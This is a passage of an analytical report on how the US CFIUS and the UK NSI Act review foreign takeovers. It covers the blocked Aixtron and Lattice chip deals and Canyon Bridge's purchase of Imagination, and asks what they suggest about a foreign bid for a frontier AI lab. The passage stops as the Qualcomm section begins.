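# Blocked chip takeovers and what they suggest about a foreign bid for an AI developer

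## How governments review and stop foreign takeovers

Many governments review foreign purchases of domestic companies and can stop those that threaten national security. The US body responsible is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury. No government has yet publicly ruled on a hostile foreign bid for a frontier AI lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models). Predictions about such a bid therefore have to be based on semiconductor cases and one Chinese decision about Manus, an AI developer whose owners wanted to sell.

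The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) lists all 11 deals that US presidents have prohibited since 1990. Four of the targets were in the semiconductor business and none was an AI lab. But a foreign company could have bid for a privately held lab and withdrawn without the public hearing of it, because CFIUS may not disclose what companies file with it and will not confirm or deny that it has received a filing.

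A hostile bid is an attempt to buy a company against the wishes of its board. Since the board will not sign a merger agreement, the bidder appeals directly to the shareholders, offering to buy their shares or asking them to elect different directors. A campaign to elect different directors is called a proxy contest, because most shareholders of a large company never attend its meetings and instead authorize somebody else, a proxy, to vote for them. The bidder and the board compete to collect those authorizations. If the bidder's candidates win, the new board can approve the sale that the old one refused.

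A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model.

### What Section 721 covers

The American law grew out of a fight over a chip company. In 1987 the Japanese electronics maker Fujitsu gave up its plan to buy Fairchild Semiconductor after fierce opposition from security and trade officials and the US chip industry. Fairchild already had a foreign owner, Schlumberger of France. Abdelhady's *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment* recounts that even after the plan was dropped, its opponents complained that the government had no legal power to forbid such a purchase. Congress created that power in 1988 with Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prohibit or undo a foreign takeover of a US business. CFIUS had existed since 1975,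 but mostly as an observer.

Section 721 applies when a deal could give a foreign person control of a US business. The term "US business" covers anyone engaged in interstate commerce in the United States, including the American branch of a company headquartered abroad.

Under the Treasury's 2020 regulations, available through GovInfo, a foreign person is a foreign national, government or entity, or any entity they control, wherever it is incorporated. A company organized in the United States is therefore a foreign person if a foreign parent controls it, but a company organized and operating only abroad is not if US nationals ultimately own and control it. A foreign buyer cannot avoid the rules by giving money to a US citizen to buy the shares on its behalf, because the regulations treat that arrangement as a covered deal too.

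Control means the power to decide important matters for a company, whether or not anyone uses that power, and it does not require a majority of the shares. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, the official online text of the rule, gives examples of borderline cases. A foreign fund has control if it buys 7 percent of the votes and the right to terminate the company's significant contracts, as does a buyer with 9 percent and a veto over the dismissal of senior executives. A buyer with 13 percent, one board seat out of seven and only standard minority protections does not have control. Important matters include selling the main assets, relocating research facilities, setting the company's policy on nonpublic technical information and choosing which employees get access to sensitive technology.

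The definition of control includes proxy voting, and the regulations count a person who solicits proxies as a party to a transaction. A hostile bidder can therefore come under CFIUS review through a proxy contest, before it has bought the company. Buying assets also counts as a takeover if the assets add up to a business. In one of the Treasury's examples, an idle factory qualifies because its equipment still works, its customer lists are current and some key former employees have agreed to come back. A license to manufacture with a company's technology does not qualify on its own.

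### How a case starts, and how long it takes

Filing is mostly voluntary. Buyer and seller usually send CFIUS a written notice together because clearance brings a safe harbor, meaning that neither CFIUS nor the president will reopen the deal unless, for instance, somebody misled CFIUS or broke the conditions of approval. The parties can instead file a shorter form called a declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days. CFIUS may respond by requesting the full notice, as it did for about a quarter of the declarations in 2025.

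Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.501* and the rule that follows it, one party to a takeover may file alone. The example given is a hostile takeover, where the bidder has no cooperating seller. The party that files must describe itself in full and the other side as far as it reasonably can. The rules don't limit this option to the buyer, so a target that wants protection can report its own bidder.

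The agencies can also start a case without a filing from the parties. An official of Under Secretary rank or above at any member agency may submit an agency notice, which takes effect on receipt. Agencies have three years after a deal closes to submit one; after that, only the committee's chair can, in consultation with the other members. A deal that the parties never filed therefore stays open to review indefinitely. CFIUS staff look for such deals. According to *CFIUS at 50* (2026), an analysis of the committee's latest figures by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, they found thousands in 2025, examined 90 closely, opened inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine.

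Once CFIUS accepts a notice, it has 45 days for a first review. If it sees an unresolved threat, or if a foreign government controls the buyer, it normally investigates for up to 45 more days, which it can extend once by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to announce a decision. A single pass through the process can therefore take up to 120 days. Before 2018, the first review was limited to 30 days (U.S. Code, 2006), and the Aixtron, Lattice and Qualcomm reviews all followed that earlier timetable.

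Difficult cases often take more than one round of review. The parties may ask to withdraw their notice and file it again, which starts a new 45-day review. CFIUS reported to Congress that parties withdrew 61 of 207 notices in 2025 and refiled 51 of them, usually because CFIUS had told them it saw a security risk and they wanted more time to consider its terms. The parties abandoned the other ten deals, seven over security and three for commercial reasons. Withdrawal needs CFIUS's approval, and CFIUS can attach protections that stay in force until the parties refile or abandon the deal, so they cannot avoid oversight by withdrawing and then closing the deal. Lapses in government funding can also delay cases. In 2025, they froze the deadlines in active cases for more than 120 days in total.

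### How CFIUS weighs a deal, and what the president must find

CFIUS treats national security risk as a function of three things:

risk = f(threat, vulnerability, consequence)

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the buyer's intent and capability to harm US national security. Vulnerability is the extent to which the nature of the target's business leaves national security open to harm. Consequence is what could reasonably follow if the buyer exploited that vulnerability. If a state-owned company from a rival country and a Canadian pension fund bid for the same chip plant, they would pose very different threats, even though the plant's vulnerability would be the same.

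The formula has no numbers in it, so it serves more to organize an argument than to calculate an answer. For the buyer, CFIUS's report to Congress mentions government control, the home country's record on weapons proliferation, and ties to third parties who might do harm even if the buyer would not. For the target, it mentions chip design and fabrication, products with few alternative suppliers, and fields where losing US technological competitiveness would be damaging. In July 2026 CFIUS also published a matrix of the eight kinds of risk it most often finds, including technology transfer, with sample remedies for each.

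Those remedies, known as mitigation, are conditions that let a deal proceed. CFIUS may limit the transfer of intellectual property, restrict who can enter a facility or see certain information, require that operations stay in the United States, or place the foreign owner's voting rights with a trustee the government accepts. Under Section 721, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2018), CFIUS may accept such terms only if it determines that they resolve the security concern, considering whether they are likely to work and whether the government can verify and monitor compliance. CFIUS cleared 15 of the 2025 notices on the basis of mitigation agreements, and at the end of that year it was monitoring 234 sets of conditions, some many years old.

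If mitigation would not resolve the risk and the parties do not abandon the deal, CFIUS refers it to the president, who may suspend or prohibit it. The president must first find "credible evidence" for believing that the foreign buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". The president must also find that no other law gives adequate authority to deal with the problem, leaving aside the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute on economic emergencies.

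Neither finding is hard to make. The president needs credible evidence that the buyer might cause harm, but does not have to show that it has done anything wrong or plans to. A company might dispute the second finding by arguing that export controls already keep its technology in the country, but the statute leaves that question to the president's judgment and bars courts from reviewing either finding.

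If a deal has already closed, the government can order divestment, which forces the buyer to sell what it bought. This can be slow. In 2025 the president ordered the Chinese company Suirui to give up Jupiter Systems, an audiovisual equipment business it had bought in 2020. Suirui did not comply, and according to Kirkland & Ellis, a Justice Department lawsuit to enforce the order was still under way in 2026.

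### What the 2018 reform added

The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) of August 2018 is the largest change to this system since 1988. Until then, according to the *CFIUS Handbook* (2024), CFIUS could review a deal only if it might give a foreign person control. FIRRMA extended review to minority stakes in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A stake of any size is covered if it gives the investor access to nonpublic technical information, a seat or observer's chair on the board, or a say in decisions about the sensitive technology or data, so even a 4 percent stake with the right to observe board meetings qualifies.

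FIRRMA also made some filings mandatory. Parties must now file when a foreign government is acquiring a substantial interest in one of these sensitive businesses, and when the target's critical technology would need a US export authorization. Whether an AI model counts as critical technology therefore depends largely on export-control lists. CFIUS can review a foreign purchase of control over any company, whether or not its technology is classified as critical. The classification determines whether the buyer has to file in advance, and whether the law covers a small stake at all.

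Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from the US rules on minority stakes. The exemption doesn't cover buying control, so a British company bidding for an entire US lab would face the same review as any other foreign buyer.

Finally, FIRRMA gave CFIUS an express power to suspend a proposed or pending deal during its review. That March, before the law passed, CFIUS had already delayed a shareholder vote at Qualcomm with an interim order, which temporarily freezes a deal or a step towards one. For deals that have already closed, CFIUS can impose interim conditions on the parties until the review is over.

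### The UK's National Security and Investment Act

The United Kingdom later adopted a comparable system in the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (the NSI Act), which took full effect on January 4, 2022. Its central tool is the call-in, a minister's decision to open a full review of an acquisition before or after it closes. Anyone buying more than 25 percent of a company active in one of the listed sensitive sectors, 17 of them when the Act took effect, must notify the government and wait for approval; if they close without it, the deal is legally void. In other sectors notification is voluntary, but a minister can still call a deal in within six months of learning about it, up to five years after it closed. Ministers may also call in deals that closed from November 12, 2020 onward, more than a year before the Act took full effect. Unlike Section 721, the Act applies to buyers of any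 nationality, including British ones. Officials screen a notified deal within 30 working days, and a full review takes another 30, which the minister can extend by 45. During the review the minister can issue an interim order to halt further steps in the deal. The minister then either clears the deal or makes a final order, which can attach conditions, block the purchase or require divestment. To make a final order, the minister must conclude that a risk to national security is more likely than not, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate.

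## Aixtron, 2016: blocking a German company's sale through its US business

Aixtron, based in Herzogenrath, Germany, makes equipment for producing semiconductors. In 2016 its board agreed to a takeover by a Chinese investment fund, but President Barack Obama prohibited the fund from acquiring Aixtron's American business. That business employed only about a fifth of the staff, yet the offer for the whole company lapsed within a week. Obama was the first president to use Section 721 to stop a deal before it closed. The two earlier orders, in 1990 and 2012, had forced Chinese-owned buyers to give up businesses they already held.

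### The offer and the money behind it

Aixtron had lost money every year since 2012, although its annual loss had shrunk from €145.4 million that year to €29.2 million in 2015. In December 2015 it disclosed that a Chinese customer, San'an Optoelectronics, had reduced a large order. According to Aixtron's *Annual Report 2016* (2017), takeover talks with Chinese investors had been expected since autumn 2015.

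On May 23, 2016, Aixtron (2016) announced that Fujian Grand Chip Investment Fund would offer €6 in cash per share. The price valued the company at about €670 million and was 50.7 percent above the average share price of the previous three months. Aixtron's executives and its supervisory board, which in a German company appoints and oversees the executives, supported the sale. They argued that the buyer would help Aixtron keep funding research and compete in China. Grand Chip promised to keep the headquarters, patents and research sites where they were. It was to nominate four of the six supervisory board members. Grand Chip Investment (2016) reported that holders of about 72.9 percent of the shares had accepted the offer by October 21, more than the 50.1 percent it required.

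The fund bid through a German company it had set up for the purpose. Zhendong Liu, a Chinese businessman, owned 51 percent of the fund, and a firm called Xiamen Bohao Investment owned the rest. Accounts differ on whether the Chinese state held a share. Aixtron described Bohao as the vehicle of two private investors. According to the law firm Orrick's *Six Crucial Points About the Prohibition on Chinese Investors' Acquisition* (2016), the city government of Xiamen financed Bohao but reportedly did not own any of it. The Treasury said that some of the investors behind the bid had "Chinese government ownership", but the statement quoted in the law firm Covington's *President Obama Blocks Chinese Acquisition of Aixtron SE* (2016) does not name them.

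The evidence of state financing is firmer. Liu's fund planned to contribute about €231 million of its own money and borrow the rest. The Treasury said part of the funding would come from Sino IC Leasing, which belonged to a government-supported fund for building up China's chip industry. Grand Chip Investment's *Tender Offer Statement*, the bidder's filing with US securities regulators, lists a commitment letter that Sino IC Leasing signed four days before the offer became public, as well as payment guarantees from branches of three Chinese banks. State money behind a private fund became an issue again in the Lattice case a year later.

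### What Aixtron's machines make

Aixtron specializes in machines for metal-organic chemical vapor deposition. Gases carrying metal compounds flow over a heated wafer, react at its surface and leave a very thin layer of crystal. By changing the gases, the operator can stack layers of different compound semiconductors, which combine two or more elements instead of using silicon alone. Manufacturers use these layered crystals in LEDs, lasers and power electronics.

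Gallium nitride is one of these compounds. It withstands higher voltages and temperatures than silicon, so a gallium nitride transistor can amplify radio signals to high power without failing. A radar with these transistors can transmit more power from an antenna of the same size, so it can detect smaller or more distant objects. This is valuable in missile defense, where the radar has to detect an incoming missile early enough for an interceptor to reach it. LED factories and radar chip makers can use the same deposition process. Aixtron did not design its machines for military use, but analysts cited in Fortune's *The U.S. Is Leaning on Germany to Block a Chinese Takeover* (2016) thought a buyer could adapt them, with some difficulty.

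Obama's order did not mention gallium nitride. Orrick inferred the material's importance from the American unit's expertise and from a similar case in January 2016, when CFIUS's opposition led the Dutch company Philips to abandon the sale of its LED business, Lumileds, to a Chinese-led group. Lumileds reportedly also had gallium nitride technology.

The Treasury described the danger more broadly. It was concerned about military uses of everything Aixtron had learned, its "overall technical body of knowledge", and said the US business had contributed to that knowledge. Covington pointed out that CFIUS had never before said publicly that the know-how of a company's people could be a security concern. Export controls can keep a particular machine out of a country, but a buyer of Aixtron would also have acquired the engineers who knew how to design later machines.

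### Germany withdraws its approval

The German economy ministry cleared the takeover on September 8, 2016. On October 21 it withdrew the clearance and reopened its review, and Aixtron heard late that evening, according to Semiconductor Today's *Germany withdraws clearance of Grand Chip Investment's takeover of Aixtron* (2016). The main period for shareholders to accept the offer ended at midnight the same day. Matthias Machnig, the deputy economy minister, told the newspaper *Die Welt* that the government had received new security-related information.

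Another German newspaper, *Handelsblatt*, reported that the information came from the United States. Citing German intelligence sources, it said US officials had shown evidence to representatives of German ministries at the US embassy in Berlin but had refused to hand it over. A Reuters summary of the report, carried by Fortune, dates the meeting to the same Friday, October 21. The ministry declined to discuss the origin or nature of the information. The law firm Dechert (2016) states as fact that the US government passed on the concerns, whereas Covington attributes the claim to press reports. The timing fits *Handelsblatt*'s account of the meeting, but that account comes from anonymous sources.

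Aixtron's shares fell 7.1 percent to €4.84 on the day of the report. The ministry expected its new review to take two to three months once it had the documents, so the German case was still open when the Americans decided.

### The president's order

Aixtron and Grand Chip had notified CFIUS of the deal on July 1. The 75 days then allowed for review and investigation ended on November 17, so they must have started in early September. Either CFIUS took about two months to accept the notice, or the parties withdrew it and filed again.

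CFIUS told the companies that their proposals so far offered no reasonable way to mitigate the risk, and advised them to abandon the entire transaction. Most parties give up at that point. Aixtron and Grand Chip refused, according to Aixtron's *Tender Offer by Grand Chip Investment GmbH / Referral of CFIUS Decision* (2016), and the case went to the president.

The companies had reportedly offered to give control of the US business to a US trust run by American citizens. Orrick thought the companies could have argued, "with some justification", that the trust removed foreign control of the business and with it the president's power to act. The Treasury's statement suggests why the offer failed. If the concern was Aixtron's knowledge as a whole, a trust over the California subsidiary would have left much of that knowledge with the German parent, which Grand Chip would have owned.

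Obama issued his order on December 2, the last of the 15 days he had. The text, in the Federal Register's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of a Controlling Interest in Aixtron SE* (2016), prohibited Grand Chip and its owners from acquiring three things:

- the California subsidiary, AIXTRON, Inc.;
- any other Aixtron asset used in, or held for the benefit of, the subsidiary's business in the United States;
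- Aixtron's interests in US patents and pending US patent applications connected with that business.

The order also prohibited any equivalent deal through affiliates. The parties had 30 days to abandon the acquisition, though CFIUS could extend the deadline by up to 90 days. They also had to report on their compliance every week.

### Why the whole deal collapsed

At the end of September 2016, 136 of Aixtron's 713 employees worked in the United States. The US business accounted for a little over 20 percent of sales in 2015, according to Semiconductor Today's *Obama bars Fujian Grand Chip's takeover of Aixtron's US business* (2016). On December 3, Aixtron pointed out that Obama's order did not prohibit Grand Chip from buying Aixtron's shares.

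But a controlling stake in the German parent would have included control of the California subsidiary. To comply with the order, Aixtron would first have had to separate its US business, including the patents, and put it beyond the buyer's control. A US patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making or selling an invention in the country. The remaining company would have lost that protection, and the patents' new owner might have been able to shut it out of the American market. The trade journalist Peter Clarke similarly wrote in *President Obama blocks Chinese bid for Aixtron* that losing the US patents and operations could effectively block the deal, even though the order did not cover the shares.

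Grand Chip did not attempt such a separation. It had made its offer conditional on clearance from CFIUS or the president, a sensible precaution against buying a company and later having to sell part of it. After Obama refused, Grand Chip could not meet that condition, and on December 8 it announced that the offer had lapsed. It had bought no shares, and the shareholders who had accepted the offer got theirs back.

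The deal formally failed because the condition was not met, but Dechert attributes the outcome to the US order and the unfinished German review together. Grand Chip would have faced both even if it had never asked for American clearance. The case therefore doesn't show that the US order alone would have stopped a buyer that had Germany's firm approval and was willing to give up the American business.

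Shen Danyang, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, accused the United States of interfering with normal business in the name of national security, according to Fortune's *China Is Angry With the Obama Administration for Blocking This Merger* (2016). The Foreign Ministry had already objected to the "politicization" of a commercial takeover. In 2026 China also claimed authority over a company abroad when it reversed Meta's purchase of Manus.

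### Did Aixtron need the buyer?

When the offer was announced, chief executive Martin Goetzeler said the deal would let Aixtron address its short-term challenges and strengthen its long-term prospects. After the deal failed, the company warned it would have to bring costs and income back into balance, possibly by cutting jobs. It began looking for partners to share the cost of developing new products, and aimed for an operating profit in 2018.

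The company's position was already improving. Its net loss fell to €24 million in 2016, and it took €225.1 million in orders that year, the most since 2011. In 2017 it sold its equipment line for memory chips, based at the California subsidiary, to the South Korean company Eugene Technology. CFIUS also reviewed that sale and found no unresolved security concerns, according to Evertiq's *CFIUS approves the sale of Aixtron's memory product line*. Both the buyer and the technology differed from those in the blocked deal, so the approval does not show which mattered more in 2016.

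Ten years after the failed takeover, Aixtron is still independent. In the third quarter of 2026 it took orders worth €274.9 million, more than in the whole of 2016. Orders for the first nine months came to €660.9 million, close to the price Grand Chip had offered for the entire company. Aixtron's *AI-driven demand fuels strong order momentum* (2026) attributes the growth mainly to demand for equipment used to make lasers that carry data in AI data centers.

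Aixtron did not need Grand Chip to survive or to keep developing its products. It is impossible to know whether it would have grown faster with Chinese money, and few people in 2016 could have foreseen the demand from AI data centers. When the deal was blocked, shareholders who wanted to sell lost an offer of €6 for shares that had traded below €5 in late October.

### How far US power reached

Covington explains that selling goods to American customers does not by itself bring a foreign company under Section 721. The law covers a US business only to the extent of its US activities. Aixtron had a subsidiary with its own staff, and it held US patents. The order's wording might even have covered property in Germany, if Aixtron used it for the benefit of the California company. Covington expected any court challenge to focus on that point, but the offer lapsed before a court could consider it.

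The United States also does not block every Chinese purchase that it could. In August 2016, CFIUS cleared the $43 billion takeover of Syngenta, a Swiss seed and pesticide company, by the state-owned China National Chemical Corporation. That buyer had closer ties to the Chinese state than Grand Chip did, and the deal was more than 50 times as large. The United States most likely treated the two deals differently because of what each target company knew how to make.

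A government can therefore stop a takeover abroad if the buyer cannot easily do without the part of the target under that government's jurisdiction. The local unit's share of staff or sales matters less. A foreign company with only a sales office in the United States could close or sell the office and go ahead with the deal. But Aixtron's American engineers had helped develop the technology that Grand Chip wanted to buy, and US patents protected that technology in an important market.

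## Lattice Semiconductor, 2017: a US-managed fund with Chinese state money

Lattice Semiconductor, a chip company in Portland, Oregon, agreed in autumn 2016 to sell itself to Canyon Bridge Capital Partners for $1.3 billion. Canyon Bridge was a new private equity firm run from California, but almost all of its money came from Chinese state-owned companies. President Donald Trump blocked the sale on September 13, 2017, the fourth time a president had prohibited a deal under Section 721. Nine days later, Imagination Technologies, a British chip designer, announced a sale to the same firm, and the British government allowed it.

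### What Lattice made

Lattice designed field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits customers can configure after manufacture. Most other chips have fixed circuits. An FPGA contains many small logic blocks with switchable connections between them, and the customer loads a file that sets the switches to form a particular circuit. The same model can process a camera's sensor data or run part of a radio. FPGAs suit customers who need a special circuit in small numbers or expect to change it later, and both needs are common in military equipment.

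Lattice specialized in small, low-power FPGAs that were less advanced than the larger, faster ones from Xilinx and Altera. According to the law firm Cooley's *M&A Lessons Learned from the Blocked Chinese Acquisition of Lattice Semiconductor* (2017), Lattice's chips went into networking equipment, digital cameras and smartphones, including the iPhone. The US military was also a customer, although Lattice had reportedly "largely exited" the defense business by the time of the proposed sale.

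A basic chip can still be a security concern because of where it is used. The company that designs an FPGA and writes the software for programming it could hide a flaw that customers would struggle to find, or stop supplying a part that existing equipment depends on. *President Trump Blocks Sale of Lattice Semiconductor to Private Equity Fund* (Simpson Thacher, 2017) notes that Lattice owned no factories. A buyer would therefore mainly have acquired designs, software and the engineers who produced them.

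### Looking through the fund to its investors

A private equity fund is usually a limited partnership. A general partner manages the money and chooses what to buy. Limited partners supply most of the money but stay out of management, and in return they can lose no more than they put in. So Canyon Bridge's managers in California would formally have controlled Lattice.

The White House's *Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of Lattice Semiconductor Corporation* (2017) traces the ownership from the company that would have merged with Lattice up to the source of the money:

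- Canyon Bridge Merger Sub, a Delaware corporation set up for the merger;
- two holding companies above it, one in Delaware and one in the Cayman Islands;
- Canyon Bridge Fund I, a Delaware limited partnership;
- Yitai Capital, a Hong Kong company and the fund's limited partner;
- China Venture Capital Fund Corporation (CVCF), a Chinese company that owned Yitai.

The ownership percentages became public three years later, when a committee of the British parliament questioned Ray Bingham, a co-founder of Canyon Bridge. According to a footnote to the transcript, the Foreign Affairs Committee's *The FCO's role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK* (2020), Yitai held 99 percent of the Canyon Bridge fund that bought Imagination, and the general partner held 1 percent. China Reform Holdings, a state-owned investment company, was the largest shareholder in CVCF, with 35.29 percent. An insurer,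 two financial companies and a Shenzhen holding company owned the rest. Bingham had told the committee that China Reform itself supplied 99 percent, but Imagination later corrected him in writing.

CFIUS has not published its reasons for treating this fund as foreign. Simpson Thacher thinks the parties chose the structure to make a finding of foreign control harder. The firm's best explanation for why the structure failed is that the Chinese state companies would have received nearly all of the profits, which could have given them decisive practical influence over the managers. Bingham similarly recalled in 2020 that CFIUS "worried about influence" because state-owned institutions were the limited partners.

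Bingham insisted that limited partners had no say in running the companies the fund bought. That is normal in a fund with dozens of investors, where the managers can displease any one of them without much risk. But a manager who gets 99 percent of the money from one investor cannot easily replace that investor. Ron Black, who ran Imagination under Canyon Bridge's ownership, made this argument to another parliamentary committee, the Business and Trade Committee, in 2026. He said the investor would stop paying the managers' fees when it wanted something changed (*China and the UK economy*, 2026). Black had by then won a lawsuit against Imagination and the Canyon Bridge partners, so he was not a neutral witness. Still, the mechanism he described would give an investor power without any votes, and the US definition of control covers power exercised by any means.

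Incorporation in Delaware therefore did not protect Canyon Bridge. It also did not help HieFo, a US company controlled by one Chinese citizen, in the Emcore case of 2026.

### Three filings and an appeal to the president

Canyon Bridge and Lattice first notified CFIUS of the deal in December 2016, according to the law firm Akin Gump. Members of Congress soon wrote to the Treasury secretary, Jacob Lew, urging him to reject it. The parties withdrew and refiled twice, so the case went through three 75-day review cycles and continued after the Obama administration ended.

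They spent that time negotiating over mitigation. Lattice's chief executive, Darin Billerbeck, said in a statement carried by Converge Digest's *President Trump blocks sale of Lattice* that no foreign buyer of a chip company had ever offered more comprehensive terms. CFIUS keeps these negotiations confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge his claim. Lattice also publicly promised to double its American workforce to 700. That might have appealed to a president who had campaigned on jobs, but it would not have kept Lattice's technology from the investors.

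CFIUS and the parties could not agree on terms. Like Aixtron and its buyer in 2016, Lattice and Canyon Bridge refused to give up. They asked Trump to overrule the committee. Jalinous, Mildorf and Schomig (2017), in *CFIUS*, suggest that the parties saw little downside and hoped the new president would be more willing to approve the sale. One disadvantage was that the president has to announce his decision publicly, whereas a withdrawal can leave the government's objections confidential.

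Trump's order covered all of Lattice because the whole company was American. Otherwise its terms closely resembled those of the Aixtron order, including the 30-day deadline and the ban on equivalent deals. The order did not restrict what else Canyon Bridge could buy. Lattice announced the same day that the merger was off (Lattice Semiconductor, 2017).

### The four stated reasons

The Treasury and the White House gave the same four reasons in the same words, and both said there were others. The first reason in the White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary on President Donald J. Trump's Decision* is the "potential transfer of intellectual property to the foreign acquirer". For a company like Lattice, this intellectual property means chip designs and the software for programming the chips. An owner can obtain these without theft by asking its employees for them.

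The next reason, the Chinese government's role in supporting the transaction, is the only one of the four that concerns the buyer alone. According to the same statement, Chinese state-owned entities own CVCF.

The remaining two reasons concern government supply. One was the importance to the US government of semiconductor supply chain integrity, meaning that agencies can trust the chips they use and keep getting them. The other was the government's use of Lattice products.

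Other deals from the same period help show how much each concern mattered. CFIUS had cleared the Syngenta takeover, which showed that Chinese state ownership alone was not enough to stop a deal. In February 2017 the German chipmaker Infineon gave up its purchase of Wolfspeed, a maker of power and radio chips, after CFIUS raised security concerns. A buyer from an allied country could therefore face objections over semiconductor technology, although Simpson Thacher notes that Infineon's business in China may have contributed to them.

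Government supply was probably the least important of the three in Lattice's case. The company had mostly left the defense business, and CFIUS could have addressed much of the supply risk by requiring Lattice to keep serving government customers from a protected American unit. It would have been far harder to verify that engineers never shared their designs with the owners. If Billerbeck's offer was as extensive as he said, CFIUS most likely rejected it because no conditions could make this buyer an acceptable owner of this technology. This is an inference from the outcome, since the government has never ranked its reasons.

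### The same buyer in Britain

Imagination Technologies, in Kings Langley, Hertfordshire, designs graphics processors. It makes no chips and earns its money by licensing its designs to companies that do. For more than a decade its main customer was Apple. In 2017 Apple said it would switch to its own designs, and Imagination's share price collapsed. Canyon Bridge bought the company later that year for £550 million, according to *Imagination Technologies warns of 'material uncertainty' over future* (Ingham, 2026).

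Canyon Bridge was open about where its money came from. Imagination's announcement of September 22, 2017 described Yitai as a "Chinese state-owned enterprise". British ministers could also have read the US order, which named Yitai and its parent. But the National Security and Investment Act did not yet exist, and the Enterprise Act 2002 gave ministers a narrower power to intervene in mergers. Hossein Yassaie, a former chief executive of Imagination, told the Foreign Affairs Committee in 2020 that Britain had been "a little bit too lax" in this area.

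The government did talk to the buyer. Bingham told the committee that he had promised ministers in 2017 to keep Imagination's headquarters and workforce in the UK. The chairs of four parliamentary committees, among them the Foreign Affairs Committee (2020), wrote to the prime minister that they had heard the government assured Imagination in 2017 that its new owner was an American firm and that China Reform would remain a passive investor. This account is secondhand, so it is weaker evidence than Bingham's description of his own promises. If it is accurate, Britain accepted the formal division between managers and investors that CFIUS had just rejected.

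### The 2020 fight over board seats

In April 2020 Imagination's board was due to consider appointing four new directors at China Reform's suggestion. Some press reports described an attempt to take over the board and move the company to China, which the British government then blocked. Bingham's testimony supports part of that account.

He confirmed that the initiative came from China Reform. The investor had argued since autumn 2019 that it could help more in the Chinese market if it was closer to the board, and it had "strongly encouraged" the appointments. Three of the four candidates came from China Reform's group, and the fourth was an Australian citizen from outside it. Bingham denied that Imagination had moved any operations to China and said it did no core research there, though it might in future. Bingham, Kao and Kuo (2020), the three partners of Canyon Bridge, told the committee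 in a letter that the workforce had stayed at about 850, including 550 in the UK.

Canyon Bridge withdrew the nominations without a formal order, after hearing from managers, lawyers and the office of Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible. By then the letter from the four chairs was public and several executives had resigned. One of them, chief technical officer John Rayfield, told the committee that Imagination would have struggled to sell its designs in the United States with those directors on the board.

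Bingham argued that the withdrawal proved Canyon Bridge's independence from its investor. The committee's chair, Tom Tugendhat, was not persuaded, and his argument was stronger. A passive investor would not have proposed directors, and Canyon Bridge turned them down only under heavy outside pressure. But the Chinese investors failed to get their directors appointed, so their influence had limits, at least while British politicians were watching.

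### What the tribunal found about technology transfer

Imagination dismissed Black, its chief executive, on April 10, 2020, days after the dispute. He sued, and an employment tribunal ruled in his favor in December 2024. *Tech Biz Unfairly Fired CEO For Whistleblowing On China Deal* (Lennox, 2024) reported that Black had warned of the risks of moving the headquarters to China in return for investment.

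*Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited and Others* (Employment Tribunals, 2026) explains the tribunal's award of about $2 million. It confirms that whistleblowing was the main cause of Black's dismissal and states that Bingham, who had been willing to keep him, sided with the other directors partly "due to pressure from China Reform". The tribunal reduced most of the compensation by 20 percent because Black had contributed to his dismissal through his own conduct, including coordinating the executives' resignations.

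The tribunal's reasons contain no finding that Imagination transferred technology to China. The tribunal did not have to decide whether it had in order to award compensation, because British law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting wrongdoing, even if they are mistaken. Its finding about China Reform's pressure is still the strongest public evidence about control, because it comes from judges who heard the case rather than from one of the parties.

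Black's allegations go much further. He told the Business and Trade Committee that China Reform had invited him to a teahouse in Beijing, without Canyon Bridge's partners, and asked him to work for it directly. He said the job was to pass the British engineers' knowledge to Chinese engineers and then lay off the British engineers. He says he refused. Bingham had told the earlier committee that Imagination had not transferred technology to secure access to the Chinese market.

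A separate dispute concerns Imagination's licenses. The research group UK-China Transparency alleges that Imagination's managers and Canyon Bridge helped key graphics technology reach Chinese chip designers, including Moore Threads and Biren, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU designers received key technologies from British company Imagination Technology*. Both designers bought licenses from Imagination before the United States blacklisted them in 2023. Two whistleblowers claim the deals were broad enough to let the customers copy Imagination's technology in full, according to Computing's *UK chip designer denies accusations of AI technology transfers to China*. Imagination denies this. UK-China Transparency asked for documents from Black's case to investigate further, but the Employment Tribunals refused, and in May 2026 declined to reconsider.

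These allegations are hard to settle partly because Imagination's business is selling technology, and Bingham said a company like his transfers technology by licensing it. An independent Imagination, short of money after losing Apple, might have signed similar contracts with Chinese customers. Transferring the engineers' know-how, as Black describes, would be different, because a license to a finished design does not teach the customer how to design the next one.

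### One buyer, two decisions

The comparison is imperfect because Imagination's technology was different from Lattice's, the British government had weaker powers, and none of the evidence suggests that it relied on Imagination's designs as the US government relied on Lattice's chips. But both governments had to decide whether an investor supplying nearly all of a fund's money would stay passive. CFIUS assumed that it would not, and events at Imagination bore that out within three years. Whether CFIUS was also right to fear a technology transfer remains unproven.

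Britain's decision has proved hard to revisit. The National Security and Investment Act reaches back only to November 2020, so ministers cannot use it to undo a purchase that closed in 2017. Canyon Bridge still owned Imagination in October 2026, having abandoned an attempt to sell it because of poor market conditions. Imagination's revenue fell by almost 40 percent in 2025, to $65.1 million, and Ingham reports that Canyon Bridge put in another $37 million during 2026. Imagination's reliance on this funding would make it harder for the government to force Canyon Bridge out without endangering the company.

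## Qualcomm, 2018: stopping a hostile bid before the shareholder vote

Qualcomm, a chip company in San Diego, designs processors and modems for mobile phones and owns many of the patents behind wireless networks. In November 2017 another chip company, Broadcom, tried to buy Qualcomm against the wishes of Qualcomm's board. Broadcom was legally a Singapore company, though it ran much of its business from California and planned to move its legal home to the United States. President Trump prohibited the takeover on March 12, 2018, before Qualcomm's shareholders could vote on Broadcom's candidates for Qualcomm's board.

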